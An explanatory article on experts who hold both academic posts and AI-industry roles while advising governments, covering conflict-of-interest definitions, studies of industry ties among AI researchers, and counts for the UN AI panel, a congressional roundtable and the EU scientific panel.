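# Dual academic and industry affiliations among technical experts who advise AI policymakers

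## What is a dual affiliation, and why do governments rely on experts who have one?

Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce, a large American business-software company, and a professor of computer science at Stanford University. He also belongs to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and his official biography on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists both posts. The panel's 40 experts assess the opportunities, risks and effects of artificial intelligence. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They will publish an assessment every year, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. They do not speak for an employer, because they serve "in their personal capacity", as Secretary-General António Guterres put it in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed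 Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

Savarese has a dual affiliation, which means holding a university or public research post and a role in a company at the same time. The company role may be employee, founder, director or paid adviser. "Industry tie" is a wider term that covers any link to a company, including a research grant or a job that ended years ago. Governments often turn to experts with such ties when writing rules for AI, and those rules may bind the same companies that pay the experts. A tie does not by itself show bias or misconduct.

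### Kinds of tie

Some ties bind an expert to a company much more tightly than others. A rough ranking, closest first, looks like this:

| Tie | What links the expert to the company | Dual affiliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint employment | Salary, often shares, and an employee's duties, including confidentiality | Yes |
| Founding a company or owning part of it | Personal wealth that rises and falls with the company | Yes for a founder with a current role; no for shares alone |
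| Directorship | Fees or shares, and a legal duty to the company | Yes |
| Paid advice | Fees, by the day or by contract | Yes |
| Research grants and gifts | Money, equipment or data for the expert's laboratory | No |
| Past employment | Leftover shares, old colleagues, the chance of going back | No |

The table's order can reverse in individual cases. An engineer who left a start-up years ago but kept shares may have far more money at stake than a professor who advises a company two days a year. Grants rank low in the table because the money goes to the laboratory, not to the professor, but a professor who pays students from a company grant has an obvious reason to want it renewed.

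Members of the UN panel have several kinds of dual affiliation. Román Orús is a professor of physics at the Spanish research centre DIPC and co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing. Vukosi Marivate holds a chair in data science at the University of Pretoria and co-founded Lelapa AI. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, since 2023. The members' biographies are only three or four lines long, too short to establish who still owns shares in which companies.

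### Conflict of interest and conflict of commitment

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine), *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. It defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence "professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest". For someone advising a legislature on AI, the primary interest is sound advice to the public, and the secondary interest is usually money, though it can be a career or a reputation. Because the definition requires only a risk, an expert whose judgment is sound can still have a conflict, and pointing it out is not an accusation.

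According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, an academic who also holds a company affiliation has conflicts of interest "by definition". The Institute of Medicine's wording is less strict because it refers to a particular judgment. For example, a professor who works part-time for a maker of medical-imaging software and sits on a panel about AI in weather forecasting has a dual affiliation, but it is hard to see a conflict in that advice. If the same professor sat on a panel about the approval of medical software, the conflict would be plain.

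A conflict of commitment is different from a conflict of interest, although one job can create both. It concerns whether someone with outside work has divided their time and loyalty too much to do their main job properly. Samsa (2020), in *"No more than one day per week" seems simple enough*, separates the two by scale. A conflict of interest is the effect of a single relationship on a single action, while a conflict of commitment is the net effect of all the outside relationships, or a general inability to meet one's duties to the university. Universities commonly limit conflicts of commitment by capping the hours spent on outside work. Harvard Medical School limits full-time faculty to one day a week of outside activity, or 20% of professional time, and bars them from executive positions in for-profit biomedical businesses. Part-time faculty may hold such positions with approval, but may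 not then take part in clinical research on the business's technology or receive research funding from it.

A cap on consulting hours protects the university and its students, but does little for a legislator who relies on a professor's advice. A professor who consults for an AI company one day a month and is paid in shares is well within any such cap, but may still have a large stake in how a bill turns out.

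### How advice reaches policymakers

Governments get expert advice in several ways, some much more visible to the public than others. Testimony is the most visible. A legislative committee calls a witness, who usually submits a written statement and then answers questions in open session. Standing panels, such as the UN's, work for years and publish reports that their members have agreed on. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, von Knebel finds that such panels are cheap and quick to set up, which helps a government facing a new risk with few staff. The brief also warns that governments often reveal little about how they select the members or what the members advise.

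Governments also commission one-off reports, in which named experts review a subject. The best-known example in AI is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Governments that met at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN panel, led the writing. Closed roundtables leave much less of a record. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held a series of "AI Insight Forums" at which company executives, academics and campaigners briefed senators without the press in the room. Experts also reach officials uninvited by publishing policy articles in journals and newspapers, where a byline with room for one title may leave out the company.

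von Knebel adds two more routes. In a written consultation anyone can send in comments, though well-resourced organisations have the staff to send detailed ones. In a secondment an outside expert joins a government department for a time; Canada's exchange programme aims to bring in 50 people from technology, finance, science and other sectors. The duty to disclose one's interests changes from route to route as well.

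### Why the expertise sits in companies

Generative AI and the ideas behind it first appeared in universities, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but companies now build nearly all the leading systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 (91.6%) came from industry, 5 from collaborations between companies and universities, and 1 from academia alone. The counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that selects notable models by hand, using criteria such as record performance or heavy citation, so they cover prominent models rather than the whole field. Still, a different selection rule would not close the gap between industry and academia.

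Computing power is the main reason academics align with companies. A 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the specialised chips that train AI models) at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies also have more money. In 2021 Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US government spent on non-defence academic research into AI. Computing power was already a problem when models were much smaller. Patel, Rexford and colleagues noted in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) that a single training run of a model like Google's BERT cost tens of thousands of dollars on rented machines, and that few professors, if any, could work at that scale "without aligning with a company". Public programmes help a little. In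 September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a national AI research resource, but the *International AI Safety Report* judged that such efforts were unlikely to do much about the divide.

Companies also hold more data. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* attributes this partly to a "cavalier attitude towards intellectual property" that no serious university would permit.

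Regulators also struggle to hire specialists because of pay, von Knebel notes, and Fortune (2025) described AI companies courting new doctoral graduates with huge pay packages. Of the people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75% went to industry and 31.59% to academia, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The shift to industry has leveled off, though. The number of new AI doctorates rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of that growth went to academia. Computing as a whole shows a similar plateau. The Computing Research Association found that 61.4% of new American computing PhDs with known jobs went to industry in 2025, against 60.4% in 2020.

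The last reason is access to the models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and for several of the largest they no longer publish the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training. They share some models only with a few chosen partners. An outside professor can test how a released system behaves, but someone on the company's staff may also know how engineers built it and what the company plans next, which is often what a regulator most wants to know.

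Von Knebel describes the result as a trap: regulators need the industry's knowledge to govern it, but seeking that knowledge exposes them to capture, meaning that rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. An expert with a dual affiliation seems to combine inside knowledge with a professor's independence, though the company contract may weaken that independence. Professors can also study some questions, such as how AI affects children, courts or elections, without seeing an unreleased model, so the case for company expertise is strongest on technical questions about the most advanced systems.

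### The 2018 dispute over joint posts

Computer scientists argued publicly about dual affiliation in 2018, after Facebook (now Meta) expanded its AI laboratories by hiring professors who kept their university jobs. In a July 2018 announcement on Facebook's site, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, named new recruits from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington, Oxford and Berkeley, all of whom would keep a university position. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported that LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook and that the company had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles.

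LeCun's best argument was that a university that won't share a professor with a company will probably lose that professor altogether. A professor with a joint post keeps teaching, advising doctoral students and publishing, and the students gain access to computing resources that a university cannot supply. Facebook also gave millions of dollars to the universities it hired from. GeekWire reported that LeCun responded to the charge of brain drain by saying that the company took only one or two people from each institution and was "not too possessive about IP" (intellectual property). He added that professors of medicine, law and business had long worked this way.

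Three professors, Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, replied in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that the arrangement harms students and hinders research and innovation. Their strongest argument concerns advisers' time and power. A doctoral student depends on one adviser for guidance, funding and references, and an adviser who spends four days a week at a company has little time left and a second employer to please. In interviews the following year, Patel and colleagues, a working group of three university professors and one Microsoft researcher, found some support for this worry. They heard of students who quietly complained of losing access to their advisers because those students did not work on company-related problems. The group presented this as anecdote and said it had no detailed objective measures.

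The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a professor of surgery who also operates at a teaching hospital is practising the profession that the students are there to learn. A professor on the staff of a company that sells AI systems is closer to a medical professor on the staff of a drug maker, an arrangement that medical schools can treat warily, as Harvard Medical School does with its ban on executive posts. However, Jitendra Malik, who had moved from Berkeley to spend most of the week at Facebook, told Axios that researchers there set their own agendas and could publish results that reflected poorly on the company. Oren Etzioni, then head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, suggested an even split of time as a compromise.

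The dispute was mostly about students and research, but two of the working group's findings apply directly to advising governments. Professors were signing employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms even when they worked for a company only one day a week, so an expert may know something relevant but not be free to tell a committee. The group also warned of confusion, when such professors speak or publish, over whether they represent the company or offer "an unbiased academic perspective". It found that the old norm for joint posts, one day a week at the company, was giving way to half the week or four days, often with no end date.

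Joint posts at universities and companies have continued since the debate over them faded. In January 2024, *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations*, from UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that work together, recommended them as good for students, universities and companies. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and is now executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, while remaining a professor at NYU, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* page. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the professors who took joint posts in 2018, although Patel and colleagues asked in 2019 for someone to measure the trend.

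## How common are industry ties among AI academics in general?

If half the members of an AI advisory panel have company ties, the government may have favoured such people, or half the field may have such ties. Telling which is true requires a base rate, the share of AI academics in general who have the same kind of ties. Researchers have estimated it from professors' CVs, author affiliations and acknowledgements in papers, and payroll records. Their estimates range from about a tenth to nearly everyone, largely because they counted different things.

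### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) made the first count in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They listed the tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched the professors' CVs and websites for evidence of money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Facebook. Of the 267 professors, 135 worked on AI, and 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

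Of the 83 AI professors whose funding history could be determined from public information, 48 (58%) had at some point won a grant or award from one of the companies. There was too little public information about the other 52 to tell. If none of those 52 ever received company money, the share among all 135 professors would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 74%.

Abdalla and Abdalla also used a wider measure, which adds company funding for a professor's own graduate studies and any job at one of the companies, including internships, consulting and visiting posts. By that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with usable records had a tie. The table gives both measures, with the range of possible results given the missing records.

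| Group and tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | If no unknown case had a tie | If every unknown case did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI professors, grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| AI professors, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% | 93% |
| Ethics researchers, grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| Ethics researchers, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% | 98% |

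The counts in the table match the totals in the final version of the paper, but one of the paper's breakdowns by university does not add up. In the breakdown of AI professors with any industry tie, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the rows for ethics researchers, so the four universities add up to 61 instead of 75. The total fits the 135 professors, so the mistake is probably only in those rows. The two 58% figures are the same only because of rounding.

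Even on the lowest assumption, about two-thirds of the ethics researchers had some tie. But this measure is very loose, because it counts a doctoral fellowship from Microsoft fifteen years ago the same as a current consultancy with Google. Abdalla and Abdalla say they are not claiming that graduate funding consciously biases a professor a decade later, though they expect repeated exposure to a company's views to have some subconscious effect. They also warn against generalising from four elite universities, since companies concentrate their money on such places.

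The same paper also covers 17 commentary articles on the social impact of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, which are closer to policy advice. Ten of them had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies.

### A wider sample of CVs

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, applied the same approach to a whole research community. They picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language technology, and read what 681 of them had put online. Among faculty with enough information online, 66% had received industry funding. The share was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but 38% in Europe. The Grey Hoodie result therefore extends beyond its four universities, but the American rate would be the wrong baseline for a European panel.

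Among student authors with usable records, 74% had won a company scholarship or done a company internship. As those students become professors, the share of academics who have had an industry tie at any stage of their careers will approach 100%, and that share will no longer be useful for distinguishing between them.

To test how reliable CV reading is, a second person rechecked 20 of the authors and agreed with the first reader 85% of the time on whether someone had company grants and 71% on internships. In most disagreements, one reader found information that the other missed, which suggests that CV counts underestimate industry ties. Missing CVs could bias the result either way, because people with many ties may be more or less inclined to post one.

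### Counting papers instead of people

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using a database that extracts funders' names from acknowledgements. Of these papers, 4,801 acknowledged company funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers, and the rest named no funder.

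The figures of a tenth of papers and 58% of professors are compatible, because a professor who won one Google award in a long career counts as funded in a CV study but may acknowledge the award in only two or three papers out of a hundred. Gnewuch and Ruas call their own figure a lower bound, since authors forget to acknowledge funders and companies also give computing power, data and access to models. Their database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, so they substituted another. They suspect the dip after 2020 occurred because companies were moving their work to preprint servers and their own websites, in which case it is weak evidence about professors' funding.

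Company names in author lines are another measure of industry ties. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two long-running AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found that 1,919, about 9%, listed both a university and a company. The rate is higher in language technology. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024.

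These shares depend heavily on which companies a researcher looks for. For 2022, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* found company ties in 36% of language-technology papers, while Abdalla and colleagues found them in 14%, though both drew on the same archive. The two studies included somewhat different venues, but the difference is probably mainly because Abdalla and colleagues searched only for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. That list leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, a serious gap in a count of ties to AI developers.

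The most recent count, which runs to 2025, is *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026). It used a language model to classify about 127,000 AI preprints as academic, industry or mixed. In a check on 100 records, the models tested were right 86% to 91% of the time. Universities still produce the most papers, and university and company researchers write together less often than they would if authors paired up at random. This held in every major subfield. The common view that academia and industry have merged in AI is therefore exaggerated, at least for authorship.

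None of these counts isolates dual affiliation. Yamauchi and Katsurai classed a paper as joint if it listed at least one university and at least one company, so a professor with a post at each counts the same as a professor with a company co-author. The nearest direct count is a 2021 study by Hottenrott and colleagues of 22 million articles, which *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* summarises. In every discipline, fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university and a company. But that study covers all of science, and more than 20% of its affiliations were of unknown type. No equivalent count for AI authors seems to exist for 2025 or 2026.

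### Second jobs and moves to industry

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records for 2001 to 2021. Among researchers whose highest-paid job was at a university, the share who also had a job outside higher education rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021.

That rate is not unusual, since the figure among all university workers was 12.8% in the later period. AI researchers stand out more for the share of their earnings that comes from second jobs, which rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, while the share for researchers in all fields stayed at about 5%.

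The 11.5% is a rough guide to dual affiliation at best. The second employer could be a hospital or a bank rather than an AI company, and the sample includes doctoral students and adjunct teachers as well as professors. The data omit consulting income because American companies report payments to contractors on a different tax form. They also count people as academics only if the university job is the better-paid one. A professor who spends four days a week at a technology company, as some did after the 2018 hiring wave, almost certainly earns more there, so the data class that person as an industry researcher and the 11.5% leaves out these especially close ties.

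Professors interviewed in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether such posts have become rarer since 2021. Some saw no change, while Bari of New York University said that companies now offer millions of dollars for full-time commitment, which leaves less room for sharing professors with universities.

Full-time moves to industry have become more common. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, and reached 6.6% among those under 40. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Some of the others presumably returned to universities, perhaps still holding shares in their former employers.

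Companies also tend to hire researchers whose work has just succeeded. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors with papers accepted by a leading AI conference to similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

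### What each method picks up

| Method | Ties it picks up well | Ties it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| CVs and websites (Abdalla and Abdalla; Abdalla and colleagues) | Grants, awards, fellowships, past jobs | Shares, many consultancies, anything the professor leaves off |
| Funding statements (Gnewuch and Ruas) | Grants for a particular paper | General gifts to a laboratory, personal income, shares |
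| Author lines (Yamauchi and Katsurai; Maganur and Kejriwal) | Company posts that authors list, joint work with company staff | Posts that authors do not list, grants, shares |
| Payroll records (Akcigit and colleagues) | Salaried second jobs in the United States | Consulting fees, unexercised share options, posts that pay more than the university |

The high percentages mostly reflect grants. They provide very little information about shares and not much about part-time jobs, both of which pay the expert personally.

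Even for grants, public records are far from complete. The best test comes from a related field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft in 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For the academics who edited such articles, they could also compare public data with CVs. Only 14% of the years of company funding on those CVs appeared in published funding statements or the companies' own lists of awards. The number of editors was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%. If AI is similar, a count based on acknowledgements finds only a fraction of the grants, and a count based on CVs is much more accurate.

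The same study shows why the average academic may be the wrong comparison for a panel. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a recent tie, but 49% of the articles had at least one author with one. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of company support. Authors with three or more articles in these journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Governments recruit advisers from among a field's prominent members, so an official who ignored company ties would probably still choose a panel with more ties than a random group of professors.

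An American panel is therefore not unusual if most of its AI professors have had a company grant at some time. If most of them also held company jobs, that proportion would be well above any in the payroll data, even allowing for the jobs those data miss. None of these studies counted shares in AI companies, so there is no base rate for them.

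## How common are they among the experts who advise governments?

Nobody seems to have compiled a list of the experts who advise governments on AI and their employers, so the answer has to come from counts of individual bodies. The UN panel is the easiest to count because the UN publishes a short biography of each of the 40 members, and anyone can repeat the count in half an hour.

### The UN panel

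The count below uses only those biographies. A post at a university or public research institute counts as academic. Working at or founding a technology business counts as a company role, but a role at a non-profit such as LawZero, which Bengio co-leads, does not.

| What the biography gives | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Academic post and technology company role | Alhanai, Marivate, Orús, Sankowski, Savarese | 5 |
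| Technology company role only | Barral, Dramé, Neznamov, Nickel, Tadesse | 5 |
| Unclear | Ressa, Rokach, Song, Teo, Wang | 5 |
| No company role | The other members | 25 |

On this reading, 5 of the 40 members (12.5%) have a dual affiliation, and 10 (25%) have some role in a technology company. Savarese, Orús and Marivate are three of the five with a dual affiliation. The other two are Tuka Alhanai, who leads research at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus and is a founding partner of the AI services firm Ghamut, and Piotr Sankowski, a Warsaw professor who co-founded MIM Solutions. Three of the five with only a company role work for American firms: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft's AI laboratory in Kenya. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS.

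The unclear cases include Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, who is a professor at Columbia University and co-founded Rappler, which is a company, but a news company. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, but his biography gives no current role there. Leslie Teo develops language models at AI Singapore, teaches part-time at a university and serves on "multiple boards", which his biography doesn't name. Lior Rokach is a professor with "entrepreneurial impact", which could mean that he still runs a start-up or that he sold one years ago. No employer is listed for Haitao Song.

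The total depends on how one classifies these cases. A count limited to people with a confirmed current company role would include only Alhanai, Orús and Savarese, because the biographies of Marivate and Sankowski don't make clear whether they still work at the companies they co-founded. A broader count that accepts any kind of business, and any hint of one, would add Ressa, Rokach, Teo and Wang to the original five. It would probably also include Neznamov, who has a title at an AI research institute as well as his job at the bank. The total therefore ranges from 3 to 10 dual affiliations, or 8% to 25% of the panel.

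The panel's share of dual affiliations does not look unusual. Of the 32 members with an academic post, 5 (16%) also have a company role on the plain reading. That is not far above the 11.5% of American AI academics who have a second job in the payroll data. Those data would probably have missed Savarese, and one member more or less changes the panel's share by three points. The panel differs from an ordinary group of academics mainly because five of its members work for companies and list no university post.

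These figures are a lower bound, because the UN page introduces the members without listing their interests. Yutaka Matsuo's biography describes him as a University of Tokyo professor who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office. He is also an external director of SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology investor, according to SoftBank Group's *Personnel Change and Formation of Board Directors, Audit & Supervisory Board Members* (2026). The University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo* page also lists him as a Panasonic board member and a technical adviser to Matsuo Institute. Including his directorships raises the plain count from 5 to 6. Matsuo has not hidden these roles, since his university publishes them, but the UN page does not mention them.

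The UN biographies also leave out past jobs. Schölkopf's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a part-time post as distinguished scientist and vice-president at Amazon from 2017 to 2023, while he was a director at a Max Planck institute in Germany. His UN biography mentions the institute and his chair in Zurich but not Amazon, which is accurate for 2026 because that post had ended. The biographies include almost no information about research funding. One rare hint of company funding is the title of Marivate's chair, which includes the name of Absa, a South African bank.

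Other people's counts measure slightly different things. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members with primary positions at large American technology firms. These are presumably Barral, Nickel, Tadesse and Savarese, so the figure combines a Stanford professor with three people who have no listed university post, and it leaves out Orús, whose company is Spanish. Philanthropic ties would need a separate count. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's own preliminary report contained no declarations of members' interests, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*.

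### The Khanna roundtable

Counts of industry ties can vary widely depending on how thoroughly someone searches and how broadly they define a tie. In February 2024 Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, invited 22 academics to a closed roundtable on AI. Khanna had told the *Washington Post* that the meeting would "bring some objectivity" to a debate in which company leaders were telling Congress how to regulate technology. Three months later the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies, reported in *Ro Khanna's AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* that 15 of the 22 (68%) had ties to the companies that dominate the AI industry, and that Khanna had disclosed none of those ties.

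The Project counted anyone who had worked or consulted for such a company, had received research money from one, or had a link to an organisation that took money from a company or a technology executive. The table below lists each of the 15 once, under the closest tie the Project described. The running total shows how the share grows as the definition widens.

| Closest tie | People | Number | Running total of 22 |
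|---|---|---|---|
| Current paid work for a company | Noah Feldman | 1 | 1 (5%) |
| New job at a company, announced days later | Kristian Lum | 1 | 2 (9%) |
| Past job or research stay | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Deborah Raji, Ayanna Howard | 4 | 6 (27%) |
| Company money for the person's own research | Ifeoma Ajunwa | 1 | 7 (32%) |
| Company money for the person's centre | Erik Brynjolfsson, Rob Reich, Sarah Myers West | 3 | 10 (45%) |
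| Money from a technology executive's fund or philanthropy | Ziad Obermeyer | 1 | 11 (50%) |
| Link through another organisation | Rediet Abebe, Markus Anderljung, Lawrence Lessig, Andrew Selbst | 4 | 15 (68%) |

Only Feldman, a Harvard law professor, had a dual affiliation on the day of the roundtable. Feldman co-founded a consulting firm with Facebook and its parent company, Meta, among its clients, and was influential in creating Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content. Lum was then a research associate professor at the University of Chicago, and announced a job at Google DeepMind within days. That job is a closer tie than almost any other in the review, but a list of guests' posts on the day would have missed it.

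The ties at the bottom of the table are far looser. Abebe, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-founded Black in AI, which Microsoft, Google and Facebook have sponsored. Selbst had been a postdoctoral researcher at an institute that Microsoft helped to found. Lessig's main tie was to Creative Commons, the copyright-licensing organisation, whose later donors include Google and Microsoft. The Project also noted that Google employees were the largest source of donations to Lessig's brief presidential campaign in the 2016 election cycle. The AI Now Institute, which Myers West co-directs, launched with money from Google and Microsoft, but it later stopped taking such money and became a prominent critic of the industry.

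Four of the 15 cases (Li, Brynjolfsson, Ng and Reich) involve people connected with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Google and Microsoft help to fund. Reich would not count without that connection, but Li had also been chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, and Ng had co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep-learning team, so both would count anyway.

Most of the people named did not reply to the Project, but four did:

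- Reich pointed to the Stanford institute's fundraising policy, which rules out donations that might compromise the independence of its work.
- Lessig said he had chaired Creative Commons only until 2007 and had raised no money for it since. He added that he had moved to Harvard in 2009 to work on institutional corruption, and was building an organisation that would let academics certify their independence.
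- Anderljung, head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that the centre takes no money from for-profit companies and that its funders have never influenced its research agenda. The Project had also linked him to a Washington think tank with company donors, and he replied that it does not pay him.
- Ajunwa, a law professor who had received $690,000 from Microsoft in 2021, said that the money was an unrestricted gift with no obligations. She disagreed with the idea that academics should have no contact with the industry, since they can show companies the ethical and legal consequences of their products.

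Lessig's and Anderljung's replies are convincing on the narrow point, because neither was taking a company's money when the roundtable met. Ajunwa's reply is weaker, because someone who receives a gift without conditions may still hope for another.

The headline figure of 68% is not high for prominent academics. The Grey Hoodie count found some tie among at least 56% of AI professors, and it left out links through outside organisations. The Project has a stronger complaint about Khanna, who presented the guests as an objective alternative to the industry without telling the public about their ties. His office did not respond to the Project. The Project also wrote that many of the guests were respected experts and that some had criticised the companies.

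The strict count of one is also a minimum, because the Project searched for ties to the largest companies and would have missed a professor's own start-up.

### Witnesses before Congress

Public testimony leaves a much longer record than private meetings do. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You sorted the witnesses at 74,082 US congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types by affiliation. Government officials made up 25% of witnesses and corporations 8.85%. Universities and think tanks together accounted for 8.45%, or about 62,000 people. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together made up about 17%, twice the share from universities and think tanks.

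These figures cannot show how many professors also worked in industry, because each witness is counted under only one type of affiliation. A professor who runs a start-up counts as "university" or "corporation", depending on which affiliation the hearing record lists. Combining universities and think tanks in one category also hides a difference between them, since many think tanks take company donations.

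The study does explain why the mix of witnesses changes. The committee's chair makes the final decision on most invitations, although the minority party can call witnesses of its own. Committees invite more academics and think-tank researchers when they are exploring a subject than when they are considering a particular bill, and more when the president belongs to the other party. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it fairly neutral advice on new technologies. Committees that had relied most on in-house information then called far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, although one might have expected them to call more. The ties of the witnesses at a hearing therefore depend partly on what the chair wants from it and partly on how common ties are in the field.

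*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, comes closest to a count for AI hearings. Its appendix assigns every witness to a sector, and sometimes to two. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, and Bengio are both labeled "Academia" and "Tech Industry". Helen Toner, a researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board, is labeled "Academia, formerly Tech Industry". Witnesses with both labels do not necessarily hold posts in both sectors. The posts listed for Bengio are at a university and a research institute, and Marcus has retired from his university post. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, has only the industry label.

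Nobody seems to have published a count of dual posts among AI witnesses, but the titles listed for academics who testified allow a small one. None of the seven counted here was listed with a company post. Six appeared at the Senate hearings: Marcus, Bengio, Toner, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis and David Evan Harris, who also advised a Californian policy initiative. The seventh, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 in favour of federal law overriding state AI rules, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025).

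Zero out of seven is weak evidence. The seven were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 35%. Titles also understate ties, as the UN biographies do, because a witness is normally listed under one main post. Toner's title, for example, omits her time on the OpenAI board, which was public knowledge.

At some hearings, few of the witnesses are professors. When a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee discussed AI regulation on 21 May 2025, the witnesses included Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and the investor Marc Bhargava, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*. Thierer also testified at the September hearing. Legislators can guess whose interests are at stake when a trade association or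 an investor testifies, but they can't tell from a professor's title whether the professor also has industry ties. Dual affiliations therefore matter more to what legislators know about their witnesses than the small number of cases suggests.

### Other advisory bodies

The European Union restricts industry ties on the scientific panel set up under the AI Act, its main law on AI. The panel's 60 experts advise on the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission announced the members in June 2026. Under the Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members may not be employed by a company that provides AI systems or models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Most members work in academia, and the rest are in bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the Commission's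 *AI Scientific Panel* page.

If members and officials have followed the rule, none or almost none of them currently have a dual affiliation with an AI provider. The same rule would exclude at least Barral, Nickel, Savarese and Tadesse from the UN panel. But it applies only during the term of office, so former employees of AI companies can join. Members must also declare other interests that might compromise them.

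The Commission filled 60 seats on these terms, even with a limit of three nationals from any one country, so a technical panel can be formed without dual affiliations. It is harder to tell whether the rule also kept out people whose knowledge the panel needs. In October 2026 the members held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, and AI companies hold much of the evidence on that subject.

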